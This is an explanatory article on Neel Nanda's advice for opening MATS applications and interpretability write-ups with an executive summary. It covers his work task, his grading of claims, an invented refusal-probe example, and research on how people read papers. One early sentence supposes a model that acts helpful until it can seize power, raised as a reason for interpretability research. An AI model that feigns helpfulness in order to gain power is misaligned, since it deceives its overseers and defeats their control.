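# Neel Nanda's advice to open research write-ups and MATS applications with an executive summary

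## The MATS application task and the summary it requires

An executive summary is a short opening section that gives a document's question, main claims, best evidence and caveats, and makes sense without reading the rest. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, requires one from everyone who applies to do research under him through MATS, a training programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors. Applicants spend roughly 12 hours on a small research problem, write up what they learned, and send Nanda the write-up and its summary.

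Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how this produces its behaviour. A network's algorithm comes from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good, and nobody can simply read off how the result works. On a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the host Rob Wiblin said to Nanda that people "grow" AI models rather than design them. Nanda gives his safety motive in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an older page where interpretability mentors from several organisations describe their work. He says that a model that is helpful and a model that acts helpful until it can seize power may behave alike, but researchers might be able to tell them apart by looking at their internals.

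Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic and then as an independent researcher before he joined DeepMind. According to his MATS profile page, *Neel Nanda*, he has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about fully reverse-engineering models and more hopeful about work on practical safety problems, which may require nothing more complex than reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes. He has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, according to the same page.

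MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to its *Frequently asked questions*; it used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The main programme is a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and MATS counts 631 alumni. Fellows join a stream, a group built around one research agenda and led by one or more mentors. Most streams share an admissions process, but Nanda's has its own.

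### How the summary differs from an abstract and a TL;DR

Executive summaries, abstracts and TL;DRs all go at the top of a document, and people use the names loosely. An abstract is the single paragraph that academic papers conventionally begin with, usually a couple of hundred words without figures. It helps researchers decide whether to open the paper, and databases print it separately. A TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") is shorter, often one line, and gives the main conclusion with little or no support.

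The winter 2027 call for applications from MATS opens with a TL;DR of a few sentences, which states that applications are open and gives the fellowship's length (12 weeks), dates, pay and mentors' employers. A reader can decide whether to apply from these facts alone, without seeing evidence for them. But readers have no reason to believe a research result stated without evidence, so an executive summary has to include some of the evidence as well as the conclusion, and enough context for a reader who has seen nothing else.

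Nanda's own team writes this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain their change of research strategy in a post that takes about half an hour to read. It opens with an "Executive Summary", and the first bullet point states the change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The distinction between an executive summary and a TLDR is not firm, though. When Nanda advertised the August 2025 round of applications, he opened with a "TLDR" that was a list of bullet points.

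### The task, step by step

The applicant first chooses a problem. Nanda supplies a long list of suggestions but accepts any topic in mechanistic interpretability that lets the applicant show research skill, though he prefers topics close to his own interests. In 2025 those were "model biology", which studies high-level properties of a model's behaviour, and applied interpretability, which means trying to do something useful with the tools and rigorously checking that it worked. He also accepted basic science and existing work, but held both to a higher standard.

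Some of the suggested questions look small enough to answer within the time limit. For an earlier round, due in February 2025, Nanda proposed taking the first few lines of a reasoning model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), having the model regenerate the rest, and checking whether the answer stays the same. He also suggested picking a task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability and trying to beat a baseline (a simpler or standard method) in a fair comparison. He generally advises starting with the obvious method. He considers sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts, useful, but thinks it is easy to waste effort on them when something simpler would do.

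Nanda asks for about 12 hours of research, with a maximum of 20, and allows up to two more hours for the executive summary. He tells applicants not to rush the write-up because he values communication skill. An applicant who uses the full 22 hours spends about a tenth of them on the summary, and one who stops at 12 hours of research could spend up to a seventh of their total time on it. Because the two hours don't count towards the research limit, spending less time on the summary doesn't leave more for experiments.

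General learning beforehand does not count towards the 12-hour limit, and Nanda lets people take as long over it as they like. *August 2025 review*, one applicant's diary, describes a month of such learning. The author read a foundational Anthropic paper on transformer circuits with the help of Nanda's glossary, watched introductory talks, and worked through the opening chapters of ARENA, a practical curriculum in AI safety engineering. The ARENA exercises included renting GPUs and rebuilding the language model GPT-2 from scratch. When Nanda announced the round, applying felt to the author like a continuation of that work. Although everyone gets the same 12 hours, a person with a free month starts better prepared than a person with a full-time job, and the write-up will reflect that.

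Finally, the applicant submits the write-up and the summary through a form. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account of an earlier cohort's admissions, includes a comment from Nanda that his process relies heavily on the work task and has no interviews. In the usual MATS process for winter 2027, applicants first gave their background, two referees and some short written answers, and sat a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced on the empirical track then took standardised assessments, including three to five hours of coding, and mentors often added their own interviews or work tests. Applicants to Nanda's stream have only the document to explain their work and no interview in which to clarify it, so an unclear opening harms them more.

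### The rounds of August and December 2025 and what followed

Applicants with a good write-up join a five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks preparing part-time and the last two on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then chooses who continues to the 12-week research phase, largely based on how the sprint went. In that phase, each pair writes a paper and meets with him for an hour and a half each week. The summary matters most in the first selection, because by the second he has two weeks of full-time research to judge.

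MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* shows that the stream was taking applications before any of the others had opened. The stream also opened before the others in the next round. In *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, Ha (2025), who works in operations at MATS, attributed the early opening to the intensive training phase that comes before the main programme. Ha gave the dates and numbers for that round but did not restate the task.

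| | Due 29 August 2025 | Due 23 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions | 16 September 2025 | About 12 January 2026 |
| Exploration phase (about 32 people) | 29 September to 31 October 2025 | 2 February to 6 March 2026 |
| Decisions on the research phase | 6 November 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |
| Research phase (about 8 people) | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 |

About one in four people who enter the exploration phase therefore reach the research phase. An applicant's chance of getting that far is harder to state, because neither call gives the number of applicants.

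People who miss the second cut can still find another mentor or turn their project into a paper. Nanda reported that in MATS 8.0, the eighth cohort, five people who did only the exploration phase found other MATS mentors as a result, and that he helped eight to ten such people turn their sprint projects into papers. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer 2026 cohort was planned as the largest yet, with 120 fellows, and Arthur Conmy, Nanda's DeepMind colleague, who has his own stream, also intended to interview sprint participants whom Nanda could not take.

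It is less clear whether Nanda has held a further round. General applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026. When MATS announced them, it named Google DeepMind among the mentors' employers but did not mention Nanda. This is weak evidence either way, because his stream advertised separately for the rounds due in August and December 2025.

### What Nanda looks for, and how much of it a summary can show

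Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. He wants to see a hypothesis about a model, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He values clear writing, good taste (choosing interesting problems and making good decisions), technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism.

He does not say which of these he expects to find in the summary, but some are much easier to see there than others. Readers can start judging the clarity of the writing from the first sentence. They can also judge half of taste, the choice of problem, because the summary has to state the problem and a dull or hopeless one is hard to disguise. The summary gives less evidence of the other half, making good decisions along the way. A reader may learn that the applicant dropped an approach, but probably not whether it was the right moment to drop it. Nanda can also begin to judge from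 the main claims whether the work teaches him anything, since he knows the field well enough to notice when a claim is old.

Truth-seeking and scepticism show in the wording, for instance in whether claims match the strength of the evidence beside them and whether the applicant mentions a result that went the other way. This signal is less reliable, because an applicant can describe a careless experiment in modest sentences, and only the full write-up will expose the carelessness. A summary shows technical skill least. Even if it has a graph near the top, Nanda would have to read on to judge the code, the controls and the choice of data. Pragmatism falls in between, because a summary can at least report that the applicant tried the simple method first.

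The older criteria on the MATS interpretability page put more weight on caution. Nanda wrote that interpretability is hard, that researchers easily fool themselves, and that it is important not to overclaim. In an application, he much preferred a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but wildly overconfident one, and he suggested that applicants show scepticism by discussing the limits of their evidence and other hypotheses that might explain it. He also asked for practicality, creativity, intuition about models and enthusiasm, though he gave enthusiasm little weight because it is easy to fake. He said he would be excited by candidates who were adequate at everything or excelled at one thing.

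The 2025 wording puts novelty at the top, but it doesn't seem to be a retreat from this. Scepticism and truth-seeking are still on the list, and a small claim can be new. For example, the finding that a particular model's answer stays the same when someone deletes half of its reasoning would be narrow and worth knowing. His attitude to shared interests did change. He used to advise applicants against trying to match his research taste, but by 2025 he was publishing a long list of problems he would like people to work on.

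Nanda designed the task to judge potential rather than credentials, and he points out that five of his eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had minimal earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing very well halfway through. This suggests that the process can find capable people whose CVs wouldn't show their potential. It doesn't show how the applicants he turned down would have done. Some might have done equally well, and Nanda calls his assessments "super noisy". He also says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career, though people who hated it had less reason to write to him.

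### Language models

Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use large language models for code, prose and anything else. He wants to know how well they will do as researchers with the tools they would really use. For the August 2025 round he suggested Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He also prepared a file of about 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with key papers, tutorials and library code for applicants to load into the model.

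Nanda welcomes well-written documents that a model helped to draft, but he holds applicants responsible for the quality of the result. He judges the text by how it reads, whatever its origin, and warns, "Docs that read like LLM slop will be rejected."

MATS's general rule is the opposite, and applicants may not use a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test explicitly permits it. MATS monitors for such use and may disqualify applicants for it. The exception allows for a policy like Nanda's, but someone who applies to his stream and to others in the same year has to follow two sets of rules.

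The difference probably stems from the purpose of each application. A general application asks for answers of a few hundred words, and if a model writes those, MATS learns little about the person. Nanda receives a report on experiments and judges more than its prose. The drawback of his policy is that he can learn less about an applicant from smooth writing than he once could, because a model can tidy anybody's paragraphs. He has to look instead at which claims the applicant chose to put in the summary and whether the evidence in the write-up supports them.

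## How to build the summary: question, claims, evidence, caveats

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a guide he posted in May 2025 after supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda explained how he turns a finished project into a short statement of its results. The relevant parts describe abstracts and introductions. His call for applications, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, requires less and overlaps with the guide mainly on evidence and clarity. Applying the rest of the guide, including its order of sentences, to an executive summary is an inference, but it seems fairly safe because Nanda reads the applications himself and thinks a good introduction should work as a self-contained summary.

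### Compressing the project, then expanding it

Nanda's first step is to condense the work as much as possible. He suggests describing the project aloud to someone, then asking what interested them most or having them repeat it back. Writers can also plan a talk, or give their notes to a language model and ask for the key points. After each attempt, they check for anything missing, unnecessary or misleading.

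Talking works partly because people often know their point and forget to write it down. In *common research advice 2 say precisely what you want to say*, a research mentor describes reading junior colleagues' drafts that have many paragraphs, five to ten figures and no visible point. The mentor guesses that about half the time, a colleague asked for the point of a section gives a short, clear answer that appears nowhere in the text.

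Nanda tells authors who don't yet know their point to list everything they learned, then go through the list, ideally with another person, and ask of each item whether they would be comfortable defending the claim that they have real evidence for it. The result should be one to three claims, each with a brief reason why it matters and ideally one to three key experiments. One important claim with strong evidence can be enough for a great paper, he says, so a 12-hour project hardly needs three.

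Next, the author checks whether the experiments support the claims, whether the experiments could be flawed, and whether the evidence could be true and the claim still false. Rerunning the experiment doesn't help with the last of these. Nanda gives an example from his own work on a small network. Before he had the key evidence, he worked out which algorithm he thought the network would use, and he felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else that drew on the same branch of mathematics, so his prediction had come out right for the wrong reason.

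During this step, Nanda wants authors to write down limitations, likely misconceptions and ways a reader might conclude too much, which can later supply the caveats. He also warns in *How I Think About My Research Process* that compressing a project sometimes shows that it is messier than its author thought, and that it is then normal to go back to experiments. Applicants should therefore compress while they still have research hours left, because they may have no time to fill a gap they first notice while writing the summary.

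For a paper, Nanda then expands a bullet-point narrative (the claims, the evidence and why they matter) into an outline of the introduction, and then into an outline of the whole paper. He collects the main results and drafts the figures before writing full prose, then edits repeatedly. He recommends getting feedback at every stage, since a mentor can comment on bullet points much faster than on eight dense pages. Authors without a mentor can swap drafts with another author. For each part of the outline, authors should ask what would go wrong if they cut it, and cut it if they have no good answer.

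An executive summary is close to the bullet-point narrative, with enough context added for a stranger to understand it. Applicants can draft it before the write-up, use it as a plan, and correct it once the results are final.

### The question and the claims

Nanda's recipe for an abstract begins with an uncontroversial sentence that shows which part of machine learning the work belongs to. His example is that "thinking models" (reasoning models) have become the best at many reasoning tasks. The second sentence states the gap, which is something unknown or a problem to solve. In his example, the move to reasoning models raises new challenges for interpretability. Authors tend to skip this context because they know the project so well that it seems obvious to them.

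That second sentence would be too broad for an executive summary, because hundreds of projects address "new challenges". The writer would do better to ask whether a reasoning model gives the same answer after someone deletes half of its reasoning, so that a reader can check whether the summary answers the question. Nanda needs the first sentence less than most readers do, so it can be short in an application.

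The third sentence of the recipe states the main contribution and why it is exciting. An optional fourth explains the claim or defines a necessary term. Each of the next few sentences gives one key piece of evidence or one further claim. Nanda accepts that the main statement will lose nuance, but he also tells authors not to overclaim. These fit together if the author drops technical detail and keeps the words that set the claim's strength and scope. He lists five grades of claim:

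| Grade | What the author claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | X happened at least once | One trustworthy example, even a hand-picked one |
| Systematic | X generally happens across many contexts | Tests across those contexts, without picking the best examples |
| Hedged | There is tentative, suggestive or compelling evidence for X | Evidence that justifies the adjective |
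| Narrow | X is the best method in certain situations for a certain goal | Comparisons with strong alternatives in those situations |
| Guarantee | X is always true | Evidence that rules out every exception; Nanda has never seen a convincing case in deep learning |

Nanda says directly that one reliable example is enough for an existence proof, and that stronger claims need better evidence. The other entries in the right-hand column follow from his general advice on experiments. A claim can have more than one grade, such as narrow and hedged. Most 12-hour projects on a single model will support an existence proof or a narrow claim, but few will support a systematic one.

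The author also has to make clear what is new. When Nanda worked on a network that plays the board game Othello, earlier researchers had already used non-linear probes to find a representation of the board inside it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Nanda showed that linear probes, which are simpler, could also find the board, and he had to take care not to claim credit for the original discovery. In an executive summary, one clause about the earlier result would be enough.

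### The evidence and the lead figure

Nanda wants an abstract to include a concrete number or result if possible, so that readers can tell the finding is real and substantial. The number or result can go in the same sentence as the claim. But "91% accuracy" means little if an easier method also gets 91%. Nanda complains that people often show that a technique gets decent results when they should show that it beats the plausible alternatives. Decent results support only the weak claim that the method works at all. He also wants authors to put real effort into tuning the baseline, because they naturally spend more time on their own method.

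Shone and Dunlap (2026) make such a comparison in the opening tl;dr of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that the individual neurons they selected generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readers can infer that the method might be useful when nobody has labelled any examples. The tl;dr would be stronger if it included the size of each difference.

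Authors should also check whether their result could be noise, which readers can't judge without the sample size. Nanda thinks the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 is too lenient. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or below, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. For exploratory work, where a researcher could have tested a vast number of hypotheses, he would be sceptical of any p-value above 0.001.

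For figures, Nanda's advice on a paper's first figure is a better guide than his advice on abstracts. The author should first decide what the reader should learn from the figure, then choose a plot that makes it easy to see. If one line matters most, it can be dark and the others pale. The axis labels should be large enough to read, and key information shouldn't depend on telling red from green, because some readers can't. The caption should explain what the figure shows, how to interpret it and any essential technical detail. Ideally, a reader would understand the result from the figure and caption alone, though Nanda admits this is ambitious.

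*common research advice 2 say precisely what you want to say* goes a little further and recommends putting the claim into the figure itself. For example, an author claiming that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor could plot length against ease of monitoring and draw the trend. The advice also warns that if one sentence could replace the whole figure, the author has probably cut too much or should just write the sentence.

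### The caveats

Nanda ends an abstract with one or two sentences on why the work matters, and he considers this a good place to state the standard of evidence. An author might call the work a preliminary step, say it provides compelling evidence, or conclude that practitioners should take care when using a method. Readers learn from these phrases how much to change their minds, and sometimes what to do.

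But a reader can't tell from "preliminary" what is missing. In Nanda's plan for a paper, the specific limitations go in the discussion near the end, and his recipe for an abstract has no sentence for them. Putting the main ones in an executive summary is therefore another inference, but a well-supported one, since he thinks more highly of work that acknowledges its limitations up front.

The summary doesn't have room for every limitation. The most useful ones to include are those that would change how strongly the claim can be stated, such as having tested only one model or having thought of the explanation after seeing the data. An unusual software setting that made no difference can be left to the body of the write-up.

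### Nanda's breakdown of the grokking paper

Nanda applies his scheme to one of his own papers, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), in what he calls a somewhat stylised breakdown. The paper studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right quite suddenly. The researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon learned those, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right.

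The paper's first claim is that the network was fully reverse-engineered, which Nanda describes as a general claim about a specific model. The context needed some explanation because few readers then knew what it meant to recover an algorithm from a network's weights, but the motivation needed little.

The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a frequency k, it represents a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b, then uses trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. The main network does this at five frequencies and adds the scores, so the cosines reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

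The evidence came from a regular periodic structure in the weights and activations, and from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss (a measure of error) significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Nanda considered a good diagram critical for explaining this, and the paper's first figure shows the rotations. Its caption goes through the algorithm in order, so a reader who knows the parts of a transformer can follow it without the main text.

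The second claim is that the network builds this algorithm gradually, well before its performance on new pairs jumps. The context for this claim was grokking, which other researchers had discovered, so the paper had to explain it to newcomers and credit them without repeating too much. The motivation was that grokking had surprised many people and was fairly different from what they thought.

For evidence, the researchers designed two measures to track during training. "Restricted loss" keeps only the five frequencies, and "excluded loss" removes only those five. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary loss on new pairs stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which suggests that the network was already moving to the new algorithm. The sudden improvement came later, while weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) was removing the memorised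 answers.

The paper's abstract only partly follows the recipe Nanda published two years later. It starts with the broad area and states both claims clearly, but it has no measured result. It mentions that the networks are small and the task is modular addition, then ends with a statement about grokking in general. The researchers call the work a "proof of concept" only in the conclusion, where they also say that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their measures are specific to one task, and that they can't predict when a jump will happen. An executive summary should have these points at the top. (Nanda says in a footnote to his guide that he doesn't claim to follow his own advice.)

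According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in the controlled setting of grokking. They typically still have to analyse the finished network before applying the measure to earlier stages of training.

### An invented example, before and after

The following project and all its numbers are invented. An applicant wants to know whether a chat model's activations reveal that it is about to refuse a request. The applicant trains a probe and, as a baseline, a second classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in the request. On 500 new prompts, half of which the model refuses, the probe gets 91% right and the baseline gets 88%. The applicant tested only one model. A weak summary might read:

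> I have been curious about refusals for a while, so I began by reading several papers on them. I first tried a sparse autoencoder, but after four hours the results were still confusing and I switched to probes. I fixed a bug in my data loading and trained a probe on every layer. The middle layers worked best. My final probe reached an impressive 91% accuracy, which shows that the model knows it will refuse before it answers. I also made a word-count baseline (see appendix). With more time I would try other models.

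This follows the order in which things happened, so the result doesn't arrive until the fifth sentence. A better version would be:

> Can a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chat model's internal activations, predict refusals better than the words of the request can? **In one model, the probe was at most slightly better than word counts.** On 500 new prompts, half of which the model refused, the probe got 91% right and a word-count classifier got 88%, a gap of 15 prompts (95% interval: roughly 0 to 6 percentage points). I used separate data to choose which layer the probe reads. The probe may just be detecting wording, and I did not test it on harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and one set of prompts.

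The question now comes first and includes the comparison that matters. The biggest change is to the claim. The applicant had concluded that the model "knows" it will refuse, but a probe could reach 91% by detecting the words of the request, which the activations also encode. The claim could therefore be false even though the 91% figure is correct. The new claim is narrow and hedged, and the word "impressive" is gone.

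The baseline now appears in the same sentence as the probe's score instead of in the appendix. Stating the gap as 15 prompts also makes its size easier to judge. The interval assumes that only the probe was right on 40 prompts and only the baseline was right on 25. With those figures, the difference is not significant even at p < 0.05, a threshold Nanda finds too lenient.

The weak version's only caveat was that the applicant wanted to try other models. The new version gives a specific alternative explanation and the kind of prompt that would test it. It also clears up whether the applicant picked the best layer by its score on the same 500 prompts, which would have inflated the 91%.

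The summary omits the reading, the bug and the four lost hours. Omitting the sparse autoencoder is a closer call. Abandoning that work after four hours shows some judgement, but it doesn't affect the claim, and the write-up can cover it. A good lead figure would plot the probe's accuracy at every layer, with a horizontal line for the baseline, to show whether the small advantage appears throughout the model or only at one layer. A chart with two bars at 91% and 88% would add nothing to the sentence.

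The abstract recipe doesn't cover layout, so the bullets and bold type follow Rethink Priorities' *Using the “executive summary” style*, which recommends putting key points first and using lists, headings and bolding so that readers can skim. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda gave similar advice about emails, saying he was a big fan of bullet points.

An applicant might hesitate to send the rewritten result because it is less exciting. Nanda counts a negative result on a promising hypothesis as a valuable contribution, though he notes that many reviewers don't. If the applicant drafts this summary with a few research hours left, they can write some harmless requests that contain alarming words, run the missing test, and perhaps make a stronger claim.

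## Why the summary comes first, and where the advice comes from

Nanda thinks authors should spend far more time on a document's opening than its length suggests. He gives four reasons across *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*: most readers stop early, readers remember only a few sentences, authors overestimate what readers know, and condensing the work exposes gaps in it. He argues from experience and cites no study of how people read papers.

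### The four reasons

Nanda's impression is that many people read a paper's title, fewer read its abstract, some read the introduction or skim the figures, and occasionally someone reads everything. He himself generally ignores papers he can't understand, and usually moves on when he finds that a bold claim has a hole the authors haven't checked. In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes similar habits. He reads a few papers each month from start to finish. For most others, he only wants to know whether the paper is useful and what new thing makes it so. He reckons that one in a hundred people who see a paper's title read the paper.

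Similarly, when Saint and colleagues (2000) surveyed 399 American internists for *Journal Reading Habits of Internists*, the 264 who replied said they read only the abstract for 63% of articles. Doctors may read differently from machine-learning researchers, and people may misremember how much they read, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of Nanda's claim than for any particular number. This reason for putting the summary first also applies less well to a MATS application, because someone selecting applicants has to decide on each one and can't just move on to another paper.

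Nanda's second reason is that readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. He argues that if the author doesn't choose which details to drop, readers will drop some themselves, possibly the most important ones. Carlini allows a paper exactly one idea for the same reason. This is a good argument for making few claims, but it doesn't by itself show that they should come first.

A psychology experiment helps explain why the summary comes first. Bransford and Johnson (1972), in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, played people a vague passage about washing clothes. People told the topic beforehand recalled about 5.8 of its 18 ideas, compared with about 2.7 for those told afterwards and 2.8 for those never told. The passage was deliberately obscure, so the effect is probably smaller for ordinary prose, though a stranger may find an interpretability write-up fairly obscure too.

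The third reason is the illusion of transparency, an author's mistaken sense that readers share their context. Nanda points out that an author has spent months on a project, while a reader starts out not knowing which of many possible papers this one is. In a Stanford doctoral thesis, Newton (1990) measured a similar error. People tapped the rhythms of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise about half of them, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

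Even after twelve hours on a task, rather than several months, an applicant can forget that nobody else knows what "the second dataset" was. Carlini writes for himself as he was six months earlier, and applicants could write for themselves as they were before starting the task. *How to Write ML Papers* (Farquhar, 2024) suggests having a language model paraphrase the text as a quick test. Where the paraphrase is wrong, the author could often have explained the point better.

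Nanda says that he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Foerster, in *How to ML Paper*, recommends writing the abstract as soon as possible, even before the results are final, because it is easier to change text than to discover late that the experiments don't fit together. Gould, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, writes more harshly in a paper template that an author who can't capture the idea in an abstract probably doesn't know what they are doing. Carlini sometimes drafts the best possible conclusion before doing any research, and drops the project if he has nothing to say beyond the results.

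All of this is testimony from experienced authors, who may be wrong about what helped them. Still, this is the only one of the four reasons that would apply even if nobody read the summary.

### The equal-time rule

Nanda tells authors to spend about the same time on each of four parts: the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He adds that he is "only half joking". His reason is that he thinks the number of people who read a part, multiplied by the time each of them spends on it, is roughly the same for all four.

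The following numbers are invented to show how this could happen:

| Part | Readers | Minutes per reader | Total minutes of reading | Total with one reader who finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 600 | 1 | 600 | 1 |
| Introduction | 150 | 4 | 600 | 4 |
| Figures | 120 | 5 | 600 | 5 |
| Everything else | 15 | 40 | 600 | 40 |

An author with 40 hours for writing would spend 10 hours on each part. If the paper had only one reader, who read all of it, the abstract would take up 2% of the reading time and everything else 80%, so the same formula would give the abstract 48 minutes and everything else 32 hours.

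So the rule doesn't transfer directly to an application that one person reads in full. A better reason to polish the opening of such an application is that early impressions may affect how the reader judges the rest. Michael Black, a computer vision researcher with about 400 papers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper* that reviewers have probably decided whether they like a paper by the end of the introduction, and he thinks an unhappy reviewer rarely changes their mind. If he is right, a minute of reading near the start matters more than a minute near the end, but the formula treats them as equal.

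The formula also leaves out how much an extra hour would improve each part. By Nanda's logic the title deserves a fifth of the time, but he admits in a footnote that he hasn't worked out how to spend that long on one productively. More work on a short abstract must also stop helping eventually, though Carlini often rewrites his four or five times and still doesn't like the result. And a few readers may matter much more than others. Someone who plans to build on an experiment needs the methods section to be right, even if only 15 people ever read it.

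### Older versions of the advice

Newspapers have long presented facts in descending order of importance, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. Readers can stop anywhere and still have the main news, and an editor who is short of space can cut from the bottom. The US Army's rules for correspondence call for the "bottom line up front", so that a busy officer sees the main point or request immediately. Neither tradition requires much evidence at the top, because the reader usually trusts the newspaper or knows the sender, but a researcher with a new claim can't count on that trust.

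The chemist George Whitesides gives more specific advice in *Whitesides' Group: Writing a Paper* (2004). He tells his students to begin with an outline that contains the data and very little text, and to start it early because it shows which experiments are still missing. He and the student pass the outline back and forth before anybody writes prose. Nanda similarly prefers to give feedback on bullet points rather than full drafts.

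The computer scientist Simon Peyton Jones comes closest to the equal-time rule. In his lecture *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, he imagines a conference paper with 1,000 readers for the title, 100 for the abstract and the one-page introduction, 10 for the main idea and 3 for the five pages of details. Multiplying readers by pages gives 100 pages read for the introduction and 15 for the details, which is even more lopsided than Nanda's result. Both sets of numbers are illustrative. Peyton Jones also tells researchers to start writing the paper before they do the research, because writing shows them what they don't yet understand.

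Luke Muehlhauser's *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also addresses trust. It recommends that authors open with a summary of key takeaways, linked to the sections that support them, and then indicate which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. This is closer to an executive summary with caveats than anything in the newspaper or military advice is.

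There is little evidence that Nanda took his advice from any of these. The connection to *Reasoning Transparency* is through MATS, whose *Research Plan* (2024), an assignment for that summer's scholars, recommended reasoning transparency and included it in the marking scheme. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends two outside guides, Foerster's guide and Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. Steinhardt advises researchers to begin with the tasks that will reduce their uncertainty fastest, which are often the ones likely to fail. Drafting a summary early fits this advice well because it takes little work and can reveal that a project has no clear claim.

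### Where other machine-learning guides differ

The recent guides all agree that many readers will skim and that the opening should give them the main result. Farquhar, Black and Carlini all say that some people will go straight to the figures, so the figures and captions should make sense on their own. *How to write a technical paper or a research paper* gives the example of an author who writes in an abstract that they evaluated the relationship between baldness and beekeeping, when they could have written that male beekeepers are 25% more likely to be bald.

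They disagree about what the first sentence should do and where the limitations belong:

| Guide | How the abstract opens | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | The area of research, then the gap | Details in the discussion, but acknowledged up front |
| Foerster | The aim and why it is relevant | With the results |
| Farquhar | What the authors achieved | In a section near the end |
| Black | The topic and its uses, then what earlier methods lack | Essential, and best phrased as future work |
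| Carlini | Usually the topic, sometimes the new result | No hedging in the abstract |

Farquhar's opening is probably the best fit for an executive summary, since the reader of an application already knows the field. Carlini also starts with the result when he writes for a very specific audience.

The disagreement about limitations matters more. Carlini tells authors to state a clean but true version of the result in the abstract, because everyone knows an abstract has room for only a few sentences. Farquhar says an introduction can be "a little boosterish" within limits, though he also wants it to tell readers which kinds of evidence they shouldn't expect. The machine-learning conference ICML, in its *Paper Writing Best Practices*, asks for an objective summary in the abstract and explicit limitations in the paper. All three would put fewer caveats at the top than an executive summary should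 have. A paper's author can assume that reviewers will read the discussion section, but someone who reads only an executive summary will miss any caveats left for later.

Carlini also describes a case in which the main point should not come first. He once drafted a paper arguing that almost everyone evaluates the robustness of AI models incorrectly, and that the reader probably would too. He expected readers to think "well, not me" and stop, so he laid out the evidence first and let them reach the conclusion themselves. This is a rare exception to Nanda's advice. Even an applicant whose result contradicts Nanda's own work has less need for this approach, since Nanda asks for applications that teach him something new and has less reason to be defensive than Carlini's readers did.

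### What trials of abstracts have found

Several fields use structured abstracts, which have fixed headings such as "Methods" and "Results". Budgen and colleagues (2008), in *Presenting Software Engineering Results Using Structured Abstracts*, tested them in computing. They chose 25 papers at random and wrote a structured version of each abstract. Each of 64 participants then read one original abstract and one structured abstract. The structured versions scored 6.65 points higher on an 18-item measure of completeness and almost 3 points higher on a 10-point scale of clarity. Of the 57 people who gave a preference, 40 preferred the structured form and 4 the conventional one.

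These differences are large, but the rewriting added information that the original authors had left out, so the headings may not explain all of the effect. They may have worked mainly as a checklist that made omissions obvious to the writer. That would still be useful to applicants, who could check a draft for a question, a claim, some evidence and a caveat. The trial didn't test whether readers make better judgements about the research.

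A complete and clear summary can also mislead. Boutron and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised trial on spin, wording that makes results look stronger than the evidence allows. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions had spin, and rewrote each one without it. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials, to read one version of one abstract. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the spun versions rated the treatment's benefit at 3.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for the others (a difference of 0.71 points, 95% interval 0.07 to 1.35).

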